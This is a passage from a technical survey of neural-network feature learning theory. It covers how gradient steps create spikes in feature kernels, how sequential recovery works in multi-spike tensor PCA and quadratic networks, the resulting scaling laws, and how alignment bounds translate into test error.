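The feature kernel takes over the spike. For an odd activation with mean square 1, the covariance of the hidden features is approximately

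c²WᵀW + (1 − c²)I,

where W has the wᵢ as its columns. A strong enough spike in W therefore produces a dominant feature, roughly proportional to q·x, that correlates with the labels. Ba and colleagues conjectured a formula for this correlation on new data. They also tracked kernel-target alignment over a longer training run. It rose on both training and test data for the network above, but not when they removed the factor 1/√N from the output, which puts training in the lazy regime.

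### Test error after a small and a large step

To test whether the new features help, Ba and colleagues froze the hidden layer after the step and fitted the output weights by ridge regression on n fresh examples. Without the step, this is a random-features model. In the proportional limit, the best linear predictor does at least as well as random features, the initial tangent kernel, or any smooth kernel that depends only on distances or inner products. The error of these methods is therefore at least the mean square of the target's nonlinear part, which is 0.086 for the rescaled erf.

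If η stays constant as the network grows, the step reduces test error but does not break this barrier. For a target σ\*(v·x) and an odd activation, the reduction tends to a limit that is positive whenever η, c and b are nonzero. The reduction grows with η when n is much larger than d, but vanishes when N is much larger than d. Ba and colleagues suggest that very wide random features already perform so well that the step can add little.

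The barrier remains because the hidden units' weight vectors wᵢ stay nearly perpendicular to one another. Ridge regression then has the same error as if each feature were c(wᵢ·x) plus independent noise, and no linear combination of such features can fit a nonlinear function. Ba and colleagues prove this equivalence for any fixed number of steps with constant η.

If η grows in proportion to √N, the step moves each unit by an amount comparable to its starting length. Unit i now computes about σ(κz + ξ), where z = v·x is the signal, κ is proportional to aᵢ, and ξ is a random part that differs between units. Averaging over many units with similar κ removes the randomness of ξ and leaves a nonlinear function of z. The smallest error that such an average can achieve with a single κ is

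τ = min over κ of E[(σ\*(z) − E_ξ σ(κz + ξ))²].

Because the aᵢ vary, some units receive a suitable κ whatever the exact step size. For a bounded activation, a small enough ridge penalty and n/d above some constant, Ba and colleagues prove that the test error is at most

10τ + C(√(τd/n) + d/n).

When the activation and target are both erf, averaging over ξ turns erf(κz + ξ) into erf(κz/√3). Choosing κ = √3 gives τ = 0, so the error falls in proportion to d/n and drops below the linear barrier once n/d is large enough. When both are tanh, the error also falls below the barrier, but the theorem does not imply that it vanishes. The theorem guarantees an advantage only when τ is less than a tenth of the nonlinear part, a condition that many pairs of activation and target do not meet. In simulations with SoftPlus, a smooth version of ReLU for which τ is about 0.03, the error did not vanish even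 after a large step.

### How many directions one step can find

When the target depends on several directions, q still points in only one. *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (Damian, Lee and Soltanolkotabi, 2022) studies polynomial targets without a linear part, for which the gradient can reveal all the directions. The leading term of a unit's average gradient is proportional to Hw, where H is the average matrix of second derivatives of the target. H vanishes outside the signal directions, and Hw differs from unit to unit, so the units spread over every direction in the range of H.

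This signal is weak because a random w has a component of only about 1/√d along any given direction. Averaging over n examples leaves noise of length about √(d/n), so the signal dominates only if n is well above d². Damian and colleagues assume n is at least of order d²r for r directions, ignoring logarithmic and conditioning factors. A fixed kernel needs about dᵖ examples to fit a polynomial of degree p. With p = 4 and d = 1,000, that is 10¹² examples, compared with 10⁶ for d².

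*How Two-Layer Neural Networks Learn, One (Giant) Step at a Time* (Dandi, Krzakala and colleagues, 2024) extended this to targets whose lowest nonconstant part has any degree k. With far fewer than dᵏ examples, the share of every unit's weights in the signal directions tends to zero. With about dᵏ examples and a suitably large step, each unit's share is at least a random amount whose average is positive and does not depend on d. This lower bound on alignment covers only the directions that appear in the degree-k part of the target. If the target has a linear part (k = 1), a single step finds only one direction, no matter how many examples it uses.

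They illustrated this with 40 hidden units and the target g(z₁) + g(z₂), where z₁ and z₂ are two of the inputs. When g was linear, all the gradients lay along the diagonal between the two directions. When g was the degree-2 Hermite polynomial, the units covered both directions in d = 512 dimensions with d² = 262,144 examples.

Online training needs only about d^(k−1) examples for k ≥ 3, so the single step uses data less efficiently. But computers can process all the examples for the single step in parallel, whereas online training must take its steps one after another.

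A few more large steps help with some targets, even when each step uses a fresh batch of only about d examples. Consider

z₁ + z₂ + z₁² − z₂².

The first step finds the diagonal direction z₁ + z₂. Since z₁² − z₂² = (z₁ + z₂)(z₁ − z₂), the target is linear in z₁ − z₂ once z₁ + z₂ is known, so the second step finds that direction too. If z₂² is added instead of subtracted, the target contains only the square of z₁ − z₂, and no fixed number of such steps finds that direction. Dandi and colleagues prove this for polynomial activations and targets.

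Finding one direction can still help fit a term that also involves a second direction. In 256 dimensions, one step sharply reduced the test error on z₁ + z₁z₂, even though it had found only z₁. Once z₁ is known, z₁z₂ is linear in z₂, and random features can fit linear functions. On z₁ + z₂z₃, the step did no better than random features.

### Intermediate steps: one spike after another

Between a constant η and one that grows as √N lies a range that Moniri, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *A Theory of Non-Linear Feature Learning with One Gradient Step*, worked out in the proportional limit. After the step, unit i computes

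σ(wᵢ·x + ηcaᵢ(q·x)).

Expanding in the second term gives powers (q·x)ʲ with coefficients proportional to (ηaᵢ)ʲ. Over n data points and N units, the j-th power forms a rank-one matrix of size about √n · ηʲ N^((1−j)/2), while the bulk of the feature matrix has size √n. This rank-one matrix therefore stands out from the bulk as a spike once η is well above N^((j−1)/(2j)).

The second spike appears only when η is above N^(1/4), the third only when it is above N^(1/3), and the number of spikes grows without limit as η approaches √N. Moniri and colleagues prove that the leading singular vectors of the feature matrix then span the same space as the powers of q·x. The extra spikes let the output layer represent more complicated functions along the one direction the step has found, but they add no new directions.

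With one spike, only the linear part of the target contributes to the improvement in test error. With two, the quadratic part also contributes, by an amount proportional to the square of its coefficient times the fourth power of the overlap between q and v. The limiting error therefore falls in stages as η grows and is constant between them. If b = 0, the gradient step doesn't change the limiting error, because q contains no information about v.

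In a simulation with n = 1,000, N = 500 and d = 300, a step of η = n^0.29 ≈ 7.4 produced two spikes, which aligned with q·x and its square. The predicted range of η for exactly two spikes at this size is only about 5.6 to 10, ignoring constants. Moniri and colleagues also compared a noisy linear target with a noise-free one in which a quadratic term of equal variance replaced the noise. As η increased, the two errors fell together until η passed n^(1/4), then separated as the network began to learn the quadratic term.

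### Several small steps

In *Nonlinear spiked covariance matrices and signal propagation in deep neural networks*, Wang, Wu and Fan (2024) proved Ba and colleagues' conjecture about the feature kernel for activations and targets whose second derivatives average to zero. Their theorem covers any fixed number of steps with constant learning rates. The network's outputs remain negligible during these steps, so each gradient is nearly proportional to the same rank-one matrix. Only the sum of the learning rates matters, so ten steps of 0.2 have the same effect as one step of 2.

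The spike must pass two thresholds to appear in the kernel. It must stand out first from the random starting weights, and then from the noise caused by having only finitely many data points in the kernel matrix. The table applies the formulas to the erf example, with n = 4d, N = 2d and n new data points.

| Sum of learning rates | Squared overlap of the weights' leading direction with v | Squared alignment of the kernel's leading eigenvector with the labels |
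|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.3 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| No upper limit | 0.79 | 0.72 |

At 1.3, the weights already have a visible spike, but the kernel's spike appears only at about 1.42. With unlimited data, the kernel spike's squared alignment could reach at most 0.91, the linear share of the labels, because this feature is essentially linear in x.

### The full spectrum after the largest step

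When η grows as √N, Moniri and colleagues' description of a fixed bulk plus a few spikes no longer applies. Dandi, Pesce and colleagues (2024), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Spectrum of Learned Features*, give the limiting spectrum of the features and the exact test error of ridge regression for this case. The bulk changes shape. In their example, it widens and develops a longer tail, which they interpret as the many spikes merging with the original bulk. A few very large eigenvalues remain outside it.

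The theorem assumes that the gradient step uses slightly more than d examples, at least d^(1+ε) for some ε > 0, so that q is almost exactly parallel to v. It also assumes that the initial output weights take only a fixed number of values. That number affects what the network can learn, because each value of aᵢ gives a different κ. With an erf activation and a single value, the average response to v·x can only be an S-shaped curve. With two values, the network can combine two such curves into a function that rises, falls and rises again. In experiments with a ReLU network and a tanh target, using two or four values instead of one reduced the test error considerably.

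### Labels, residuals and the data's own spike

The calculation of q assumed that the inputs have equal variances and that the network's initial output is negligible. Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar (2025), in *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them*, drop both assumptions and also allow structured weights. They find that the gradient often has two leading directions.

In their model, the inputs have one direction of large variance, the data spike, and a bulk whose variances may decay. The gradient then has a component along the correlation of the bulk inputs with the residuals, y − f(x), and another along the data spike. For smooth activations, and if the bulk variances don't decay too fast, the size of the spike decides between them:

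- If its variance is well below √n, the gradient has one leading direction. This is the correlation with the residuals, unless the residuals themselves correlate strongly with the data spike.
- Between √n and n, both components can stand out, so the gradient is nearly rank two.
- Above n, the data spike dominates whether or not the target depends on it.

With 10,000 examples, the boundaries are at variances of about 100 and 10,000, ignoring constants. For MNIST, Sonthalia and colleagues estimated a variance of about n^1.57, and the data spike indeed dominated the gradient. For CIFAR-10 images that a pretrained network had converted into 512 features, the estimate was about n^0.71, and the component from the residuals dominated.

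The activation and the training method also affect the strength of the residual component relative to the data spike. ReLU weakens the residual component because its slope jumps between 0 and 1 and, when the data spike is large enough, an input's position along the spike largely determines which units are active. Adding random noise to the inputs strengthens the residual component, while penalising the output's sensitivity to the weights weakens it.

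Residuals and labels are interchangeable only if the initial outputs are small. If the output weights are of order 1/√N instead of 1/N (counting the factor 1/√N in the formula for f), the initial outputs are as large as the labels. In simulations of such networks, the leading direction of the gradient followed the correlation with the residuals and differed clearly from the correlation with the labels. Sonthalia and colleagues say that Moniri and colleagues use this scaling and therefore predict the wrong direction. However, Moniri and colleagues specify output weights of order 1/N, so the objection does not apply to their model as stated.

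### After the first step

None of these theorems covers long training with small steps. The multi-step results fix the number of steps while n, d and N grow. With small steps, the outputs therefore stay close to zero, and training never begins to correct the network's errors.

The predictions fail in simulations by Ba and colleagues, who trained a ReLU network on a ReLU target in 512 dimensions with η = 0.1. The network first learned the linear part of the target, as the theory predicts, but after about 30 steps it also began to learn the nonlinear part. From then on, its test error was below the limit given by the formula for small steps. Many small steps can therefore reduce the error below a limit that holds for a fixed number of them, but the one-step formulas do not predict when this happens or what the final alignment is.

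Sonthalia and colleagues tracked the direction of the gradient during training. It stayed nearly constant when the network's initial outputs were small, so the first step was a good guide to later ones, but it changed considerably when they were large. Networks with small and large initial outputs ended up with different weights even when they started from the same hidden weights and trained on the same data. When the inputs had a data spike of intermediate size, the leading direction switched during training from the residual component to the data spike, even with small initial outputs. The switch was not visible in the training loss, which fell smoothly throughout. They leave the explanation to future work.

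## Several signals of unequal strength (from 2024)

A long training run can find many hidden directions, not just the few that one large step finds. If the signals differ in strength, training recovers them at different times, and the learned vectors can interfere with one another. Each newly learned direction removes its own part of the error, so the order of recovery also affects the shape of the loss curve.

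### Which spike comes first

Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in High Dimensions for Multi-Spiked Tensor PCA*, studied a problem with a fixed number r of signals. A tensor of order p is an array of numbers with p indices, so a matrix has order 2. Each observation is a noisy tensor in N dimensions,

Y = √N Σ λᵢ (vᵢ ⊗ … ⊗ vᵢ) + W,

where the vᵢ are perpendicular unit vectors, λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λᵣ are their strengths, and W is noise. For p = 3, the entries of v ⊗ v ⊗ v are all products of three coordinates of v. The learner adjusts r perpendicular unit vectors x₁, …, xᵣ. It takes one gradient step per fresh observation and then makes the vectors perpendicular again. The loss weights xⱼ by λⱼ, so x₁ is meant for the strongest signal.

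The r² overlaps mᵢⱼ = vᵢ·xⱼ describe the state of training. Averaged over the noise, and in suitable units of time, they follow

dmᵢⱼ/dt = pλᵢλⱼ mᵢⱼ^(p−1) − terms of order m^(p+1).

The subtracted terms keep the xⱼ perpendicular. At a random start all overlaps are about 1/√N, so these terms are negligible and each overlap grows on its own. For p ≥ 3, a positive overlap becomes large after a time of about

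1/(p(p − 2)λᵢλⱼ mᵢⱼ(0)^(p−2)),

which has the same form as the escape time for a single hidden direction. The pair with the largest λᵢλⱼ mᵢⱼ(0)^(p−2) therefore comes first, and a lucky start can outweigh a difference in strength.

For example, suppose that p = 3, the strengths are 2 and 1, and the starting overlaps, in units of 1/√N, are m₁₁ = 0.3, m₁₂ = 1.5, m₂₁ = 0.8 and m₂₂ = 1.2. The scores are then 1.2, 3.0, 1.6 and 1.2, so x₂ aligns with v₁ first. After that, x₂ cannot also align with v₂, and x₁ cannot align with v₁ because it must stay perpendicular to x₂, so only the pair of x₁ and v₂ remains.

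Ben Arous and colleagues call this process sequential elimination. It begins while all overlaps are still small. For p = 3, the competing overlaps start to shrink once the leading one passes about N^(−1/6), which is 0.1 for N = 10⁶. The next overlap in the sequence may also shrink, but only by an amount of order log N/N. This is far less than its starting value of about 1/√N, so it can still grow later.

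They prove that this procedure recovers all the spikes, possibly in permuted order, whatever their strengths, from somewhat more than N^(p−2) log N observations. The detailed theorem assumes that all overlaps start out positive, because for odd p a negative overlap gets stuck near zero. Recovering a single spike requires as many observations, apart from the logarithm. The best known algorithms need only about N^((p−2)/2). For p = 3 and N = 10,000, that is 100 observations instead of about 90,000.

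The theorem guarantees recovery in the intended order, meaning that xᵢ aligns with vᵢ for every i, with probability at least 1 − 1/c if each strength exceeds the next by a factor of about (9.6c√(ln c))^(p−2). With p = 3, this factor is 16 for a probability of one half and 145 for a probability of 90%. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In a simulation of the averaged equations with strengths 3 and 1, both vectors aligned as intended. In a run of the actual algorithm with N = 500 and strengths 3, 2 and 1, the order was permuted.

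### Why matrices behave differently

For p = 2, each overlap grows exponentially at first, as in the linear models, and becomes large after a time of about

ln(1/mᵢⱼ(0))/(2λᵢλⱼ).

The starting overlap has only a logarithmic effect, so in high enough dimensions any fixed ratio above 1 between successive strengths outweighs random differences in the starting overlaps. The theorem for matrices therefore guarantees that gradient descent recovers the signals from strongest to weakest with probability tending to 1, without requiring the large ratios needed in the tensor case.

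Elimination also happens later. With strengths 2 and 1 and N = 10,000, the overlaps m₁₂ and m₂₁ grow from about 0.01 to about 0.1 by the time m₁₁ becomes large, while m₂₂ reaches only about 0.03. The two cross overlaps start to fall only when m₁₁ reaches about √(λ₂/λ₁), or 0.71, so an overlap that grows early can still shrink later.

The theorem assumes on the order of N^((1 − λᵣ²/λ₁²)/2) (log N)² observations. For strengths 2 and 1, the power of N is N^(3/8), whereas a single spike needs only (log N)² observations. The extra observations are needed because the operation that restores perpendicularity limits the step size. In one simulation with N = 500 and only 70 observations, m₁₁ and m₂₂ both became large before the algorithm became unstable.

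If all strengths are equal, the learner can recover only the subspace that the spikes span, as in the linear models. The squared cosines of the principal angles are the eigenvalues of 𝑴𝑴ᵀ, where 𝑴 is the r × r matrix of overlaps, and each eigenvalue follows a logistic curve from about 1/N to 1. Ben Arous and colleagues prove that every eigenvalue approaches 1 with slightly more than (log N)³ observations. They leave open the case where the differences between strengths shrink as N grows.

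### Quadratic networks with a growing number of directions

Networks with squared activations belong to the matrix case. Ben Arous, Erdogdu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning quadratic neural networks in high dimensions*, let the number of directions r grow as a power of the dimension d, with an exponent below 1. The target is

y = (1/‖Λ‖) Σ λⱼ((θⱼ·x)² − 1),

where the θⱼ are perpendicular unit vectors, Λ is the diagonal matrix of strengths, and ‖Λ‖² = Σ λⱼ². The student has s hidden units and computes

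(1/√s) Σ ((wⱼ·x)² − ‖wⱼ‖²).

By the argument in the opening section, the average loss over Gaussian inputs is, up to scaling, the common model's loss, where the target for WWᵀ/√s is Σ λⱼθⱼθⱼᵀ/‖Λ‖. W therefore follows Oja flow.

They measure alignment with θⱼ by the squared length of its projection onto the column space of W. These alignments are the diagonal entries of an r × r matrix G, which satisfies

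dG/dt = (ΛG + GΛ − 2GΛG)/(2‖Λ‖√s).

The lengths of the weights do not appear. If G is diagonal, the equations separate, and each alignment a follows

da/dt = λⱼa(1 − a)/(‖Λ‖√s).

This is again a logistic curve. From the typical starting value s/d, it reaches one half at about

Tⱼ = (‖Λ‖√s/λⱼ) ln(d/s).

From a random start, G is not diagonal and its entries interact, and an individual alignment can even fall for a while. The proof uses the fact that the flow preserves order, meaning that if G⁺ − G⁻ has no negative eigenvalues at the start, it has none later. Ben Arous and colleagues choose one diagonal matrix above the true start and another below it, and solve the flow exactly from each. The true solution then stays between these two solutions. An earlier analysis of unequal strengths gave a training time of d raised to a multiple of λ₁/λᵣ, which grows without bound as the weakest strength,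 λᵣ, tends to zero.

Their argument gives an explicit lower bound on alignment. At time u‖Λ‖√s ln(d/s), the alignment with θⱼ is at least

1/(1 + C(ln d)⁴(d/s)^(1 − uλⱼ)),

with a constant C. This form holds until the strongest direction that the proof leaves out would emerge. After that, the guaranteed growth rate depends on the gap between λⱼ and the strength of that direction.

As d tends to infinity, the bound jumps from 0 to 1 at u = 1/λⱼ. For realistic dimensions, the logarithmic factor delays the rise. With d = 100,000, s = 10 and C = 1, the bound for the strongest direction passes one half only at about twice the limiting time.

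In this setting, the loss falls while the directions align, at least to leading order. The hidden units start with length about 1, so there is no silent phase like the one that tiny initial weights produce.

### From separate steps to a power law

Now suppose that the strengths fall as λⱼ = j^(−β). Direction j is learned at about u = j^β, so by time u the student has learned the first u^(1/β) directions. The remaining error is the energy of the others, as a share of the total:

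Σ j^(−2β) over j > u^(1/β), divided by Σ j^(−2β) over all j.

For β > ½, the total is finite as r grows. Replacing the upper sum by an integral gives

error ≈ constant · u^(−(2β−1)/β).

With β = 1, the error is proportional to 1/u. About 5.8% of the initial error remains after ten directions have been recovered, and 0.6% after a hundred. Each direction is recovered abruptly, but the steps become so small and numerous that the total error looks smooth. The moving front in two-layer linear networks smooths the loss in a similar way.

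A student with s hidden units can learn at most s directions, which leaves an error of order s^(−(2β−1)). The scaling law for β > ½ is therefore

error ≈ u^(−(2β−1)/β) + s^(−(2β−1)),

apart from constant factors. For β = 1, ten times the width reduces the second term tenfold. Ben Arous and colleagues point out that measured scaling laws for language models have the same form, with one term for the amount of data and one for the size of the model. A power law is thus possible even though the features move during training, whereas most earlier derivations kept them fixed.

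For β < ½, the weak directions together hold most of the energy. The student must then learn a fixed fraction of all r directions, which takes a time of order r log d, and the limiting error is

1 − Ct^((1−2β)/β),

with t in units of r log d, until the student runs out of width or directions. If β = ¼ and s = r/2, the student can learn the stronger half of the directions, but 29% of the error remains. If β = 0, all directions have equal strength and the curve has a single step.

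*Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani, Wu and Lee, 2025) derives such laws for activations with information exponent above 2. Many abrupt recoveries again add up to a smooth loss curve. Ben Arous and colleagues, who describe it as a companion work, explain that the directions decouple when the exponent is above 2. The tensor results above suggest why. For p ≥ 3, one overlap becomes large while the others have barely grown, whereas for p = 2 several grow together. A higher exponent lengthens the wait before each direction is recovered, but from equal starting overlaps the wait is still proportional to 1/λⱼ. Summing the unlearned energy therefore gives the same power of training time.

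### Samples, and tests beyond quadratic activations

Each step uses one fresh example, so the number of steps equals the number of samples. Ben Arous and colleagues keep the columns of W perpendicular and of unit length during training, as in the tensor problem, so this phase finds only the subspace. A final regression on about s²(ln d)⁵ further examples sets the amplitudes. The error then follows the scaling law above, with η times the number of steps in place of training time.

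For β > ½, about d examples are enough, apart from powers of log d. For β < ½, the theorem requires about d·r^(1+β) examples, though the paper conjectures that dr would suffice. With d = 10,000, r = 1,000 and β = ¼, that is about 5.6 × 10⁷ examples under the theorem and 10⁷ under the conjecture, compared with 10⁸ for training with fixed features.

The omitted logarithms are large. In the proof for β > ½, the step size contains a factor of 1/(ln d)¹⁸, which is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ for d = 10,000. The theorem therefore shows how the sample size scales with d, but the sample size it gives is far too large to be a practical prediction.

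Simulations indicate that the power laws appear under ordinary conditions. The researchers trained networks on targets with 2,400 directions in 5,000 dimensions, using unlimited data and an activation with a linear and a quadratic part. The loss first dropped as the networks learned the linear part. It then followed a power law with exponent 1.08 for β = 1 and 1.38 for β = 3/2, close to the predicted 1 and 1.33. ReLU networks showed a similar middle phase, but the slope changed again late in training, probably because of ReLU's higher-degree parts.

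### Wide networks that reuse their data

These scaling laws assume unlimited data or a fresh example at every step. In their January 2026 paper on quadratic networks, Martin and colleagues study gradient flow that uses the same n examples throughout. The number of examples is proportional to d², and both the target's rank and the student's width are proportional to d. If Z\* is the target matrix and Z = WWᵀ, their limit equation for the squared error, without a penalty on the weights, is

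dW/dt = 2[∫₀ᵗ R(t, t′)(H(t′) + Z\* − Z(t′)) dt′] W.

H is a random symmetric matrix that represents the noise from having finitely many examples. The function R describes how strongly the state at time t′ still affects training at time t, because training reuses the same examples. Both depend on averages over the training path, so one has to solve for them and the path together. With far more than d² examples, H vanishes and R includes only the effect of the current state, so the equations reduce to the common model.

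To find where training ends, they add a penalty proportional to ‖W‖² and assume that the memory fades. Late training then becomes Oja flow toward a noisy target, Z\* + √ξH, where H is now fixed and

ξ = (E + Δ/2)/(2n/d²).

E is the student's final error ‖Z − Z\*‖²/d, and Δ is the variance of the label noise. The final student is the noisy target with a constant subtracted from every eigenvalue and only the largest positive ones kept, up to the number of hidden units. As with a noisy teacher, the noise tilts the learned directions. But part of this noise comes from the student's error, so if the labels are noise-free, the error and the noise can both vanish.

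For noise-free labels and a vanishing penalty, Martin and colleagues calculate how many examples are needed for E to reach zero. If the target has rank 0.3d, a student of exactly this width needs 0.255d² examples, which is the number of free parameters in a matrix of that rank. For wider students, their formulas give a requirement that rises to about 0.327d² at a width of 0.54d and then stays constant. For d = 1,000, the requirement rises from 255,000 to 327,000 examples, still well below the 500,500 free entries of the matrix.

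The plateau occurs because the penalty on W amounts to a nuclear-norm penalty on Z, which favours low rank. Once the student is wide enough to represent the best penalised matrix, additional hidden units remain unused. When the penalty is positive, width also affects how fast training converges. The squared distance to the final matrix, divided by d, falls as t⁻¹ below the width at which the result stops changing and as t⁻³ above it.

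They conjecture that, without a penalty, a very wide student needs about 0.378d² examples in the same case. With fewer examples, the final error depends on the size of the initial weights, so the assumption that the early stages of training don't affect the final result fails.

The derivation uses non-rigorous methods from statistical physics and replaces the matrices xxᵀ with Gaussian ones. Its predictions closely matched gradient descent in simulations, mostly with d = 100. It does not cover targets whose strengths follow a power law, so the recovery thresholds do not apply to the scaling laws above.

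### Continuous flow, full batches and single examples

The limit equations of Martin and colleagues also hold for full-batch gradient descent with a finite step size, but their analysis of late training covers only the continuous flow. When each step uses a single example, sampling noise limits the step size, as it does for one hidden direction. In quadratic networks, finite steps can also break the order between matrices that the continuous proof depends on. Ben Arous and colleagues construct a slightly different update that preserves this order and differs from the original only by terms of order η². Running it with a slightly larger and a slightly smaller step gives upper and lower bounds on the actual path.

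Continuous training can be harder to analyse than single-observation updates. In *Langevin Dynamics for High-Dimensional Optimization*, Ben Arous, Gerbelot and Piccolo (2026) study a flow that uses all observations at once and adds random noise. For p ≥ 3 and a sufficiently dominant first spike, slightly more than N^(p−2) observations are enough to recover that spike. The theorem requires N^(p−1) observations to recover all spikes. For p = 3 and N = 1,000, that is a million observations, compared with about 7,000 for single-observation updates. They attribute the difference to their proof technique, not to the dynamics.

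The results also differ in whether they control each direction or only a total.

| Problem | Training | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of spikes | One fresh observation per step | Every spike, or every direction of their subspace if p = 2 and strengths are equal |
| Fixed number of spikes | Continuous flow with added noise | Every spike with a suitable starting sign, if strengths are well separated |
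| Quadratic network, r growing more slowly than d | Continuous flow with unlimited data, or one fresh example per step | Each of the strongest directions, and the total error |
| Quadratic network, r proportional to d | Continuous flow on a fixed data set | The average error per dimension (not rigorously proved) |

For quadratic networks with unlimited data, the lower bound applies to a whole block of the matrix G, not just its diagonal, so it also limits the largest angle between the strongest directions and the learned subspace. For β < ½, however, this block contains only s(1 − (ln d)^(−1/8)) directions, or all r if that is smaller. At d = 10⁶, the formula gives 28% of the student's width, so the guarantee covers every direction only if the student is at least about 3.6 times as wide as the target.

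The scaling laws are much less sensitive to individual directions. With β = 1, missing the tenth direction entirely would add only 0.6% of the initial error. The recovery thresholds for wide networks concern an error divided by d, which is even less sensitive. In 10,000 dimensions, a student could miss 100 directions of strength 1 and have an error of only 0.01.

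## When aligned features predict new data better

Well-aligned weights are useful only if they lead to good predictions on new inputs. For a linear target, a short calculation turns a bound on alignment into a bound on test error, provided the features are learned from separate data than the data used for the final fit.

### From alignment to test error

Let the inputs x be Gaussian and white in d dimensions, and let y = b·x + noise. The signal has variance S = ‖b‖². Suppose that training has found k perpendicular unit directions, the columns of a matrix A, and that they capture at least a share 1 − ε of the signal:

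‖Aᵀb‖² ≥ (1 − ε)S.

Now freeze A and run ordinary least-squares regression on the k features Aᵀx, using n examples that played no part in choosing A. If r is the part of b outside the learned subspace, the labels are

y = (Aᵀb)·(Aᵀx) + r·x + noise.

Because r is perpendicular to the columns of A, the term r·x is independent of the features. It acts as additional noise in the regression, so the total noise variance σ² is the variance of the label noise plus ‖r‖². Estimating k coefficients from n examples adds an average error of kσ²/(n − k − 1), which is close to kσ²/n when n is much larger than k. The predictor also lacks r·x, which costs at most εS. Measured against the noise-free target, the test error is therefore at most about

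εS + kσ²/n.

For ε = 0.05, k = 5, n = 1,000, σ² = 1 and S = 1, the error of the imperfect features is 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055. Regression on all the inputs can capture the whole signal, so its noise variance is only 0.95, but it has to estimate d coefficients. With d = 500, its error is about 0.95, seventeen times as large. At 10,000 examples, both errors are about 0.05. With more examples, regression on all the inputs is better, because its error keeps falling while the error of the imperfect features stays above 0.05.

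If the largest principal angle between the learned subspace and the signal subspace is θ, then ε is at most sin²θ for every target in the signal subspace. The 19-degree tilt in the noisy-teacher example corresponds to ε ≈ 0.11. But a bound on average alignment limits only the average ε over targets, so ε can still be 1 for a target along a direction the model has missed.

The argument fails if the data are reused, because the features then depend on the noise in the labels. Suppose b = 0, so the labels are pure noise of variance 1, with n = 1,000 and d = 500. The first gradient step finds the direction q = (1/n) Σ yx. Regressing the same labels on the single feature q·x seems to explain a third of their variance, but the resulting predictor has a test error of about 0.22. Fitting the same feature to 1,000 fresh labels would give an average error of about 0.001.

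### One step in a deep linear network

Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, worked out a case in which the gradient step and the final regression do use the same data. Their network has several hidden layers of very large width and random initial weights. At the start, the feature kernel of every layer is x·x′/d. After one gradient step of size η, the kernel of hidden layer ℓ is

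x·x′/d + η²(1² + 2² + … + ℓ²)(q·x)(q·x′)/d².

The second term is a rank-one spike built from the same vector q. The updates to all ℓ weight matrices below the layer move its output in similar directions, so the effect accumulates with depth. The sum of squares is 1 in the first hidden layer, 14 in the third and 385 in the tenth. In simulations of ten-layer networks, the measured factors approached these values as the width grew to 5,000.

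To test the features, Bhandarkar and Hanin apply ridge regression with penalty λ to the old and the new kernel. If K is the old kernel matrix, y the vector of labels and t = η²(1² + … + ℓ²)/n², the new predictor is c times the old one, where

c = 1 + λt·yᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹y / (1 + t·yᵀK(K + λI)⁻¹Ky).

The step adds a feature built from y, and the regression then fits the same y. The terms that could have changed the direction of the predictor's weights cancel out, leaving only a rescaling by c ≥ 1. Without a penalty, c = 1 and the predictor doesn't change.

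At any fixed penalty, then, the step lengthens the predictor's weights without changing their direction. It can still help because it makes a larger penalty worthwhile. A large penalty removes much of the noise along directions in which the inputs vary little, and the factor c restores the length of the weights along the high-variance directions. This helps if the target lies mostly in the high-variance directions. For small penalties, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that the step reduces the systematic error from the penalty but makes the predictor more sensitive to the particular data set.

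The rescaling is noticeable only if the step strength

s = η²(1² + … + ℓ²)/d

does not vanish as d grows. For d = 1,000, a strength of 10 requires η = 100 in the first hidden layer, but only about 5 in the tenth.

### When the step beats ordinary ridge regression

Whether the step improves predictions depends on the inputs. Bhandarkar and Hanin give them variance 1 + γ along a spike direction v and variance 1 in all others. The target is a unit vector whose overlap with v is ρ, the label noise has variance σ², and n/d approaches a ratio ψ below 1. They prove that some combination of step and penalty beats ridge regression with the best possible penalty if

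(1 + γψ)² / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)²) < ρ²/σ² < (1 + γψ)³ / (γ(1 + γ)(1 − ψ)³).

The ratio ρ²/σ² acts as a signal-to-noise ratio. The table shows the window for ψ = 0.2, or one example for every five dimensions.

| Spike strength γ | Lower end of ρ²/σ² | Upper end of ρ²/σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.13 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 0.13 | 0.48 |
| 20 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 1.79 |

At γ = 10 and σ² = 1, the theorem requires the target's overlap with the spike to lie between 0.36 and 0.69. It does not rule out an advantage outside this range. The upper limit only ensures that ridge regression on the original inputs works better with a small penalty than with none.

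Their formulas give the size of the advantage. With γ = 10, ρ = 0.5 and σ² = 1 (so ρ²/σ² = 0.25), predicting zero gives an error of 3.5. Ordinary ridge regression has a lowest error of about 1.08, at a penalty of about 0.1. After a step of strength 10, the lowest error is about 0.93, at a penalty of about 7. The step therefore reduces the lowest error by about 14%.

If the inputs have equal variances (γ = 0) or the spike is perpendicular to the target (ρ = 0), no combination of step and penalty does better than ordinary ridge regression with λ = σ². With equal variances and no prior information about the target's direction, this penalty already shrinks the weights by the right amount, so lengthening them can only increase the error. Ba and colleagues found that one step does help with equal variances, but the two results are compatible because their network was nonlinear and they fitted its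 output layer on fresh examples.

### An error rate from the order of the features

A trained kernel rarely provides a clean set of k features. It weights many directions unequally, and the user has to decide how many to keep. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Sensitive Minimax Rates for Spectral Algorithms with Learned Kernels*, turn this choice into a measure of alignment. Let θⱼ be the target's component along the kernel's j-th eigenfunction, with the largest eigenvalues first. In their basic model, the learner observes each θⱼ with independent noise of variance τ, which corresponds to about σ²/n in regression with n examples. The effective span dimension is the smallest k for which

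θ²ₖ₊₁ + θ²ₖ₊₂ + … ≤ kτ.

At this k, the missed signal on the left no longer exceeds the estimation error on the right. The same two terms appear in the bound for k fixed features.

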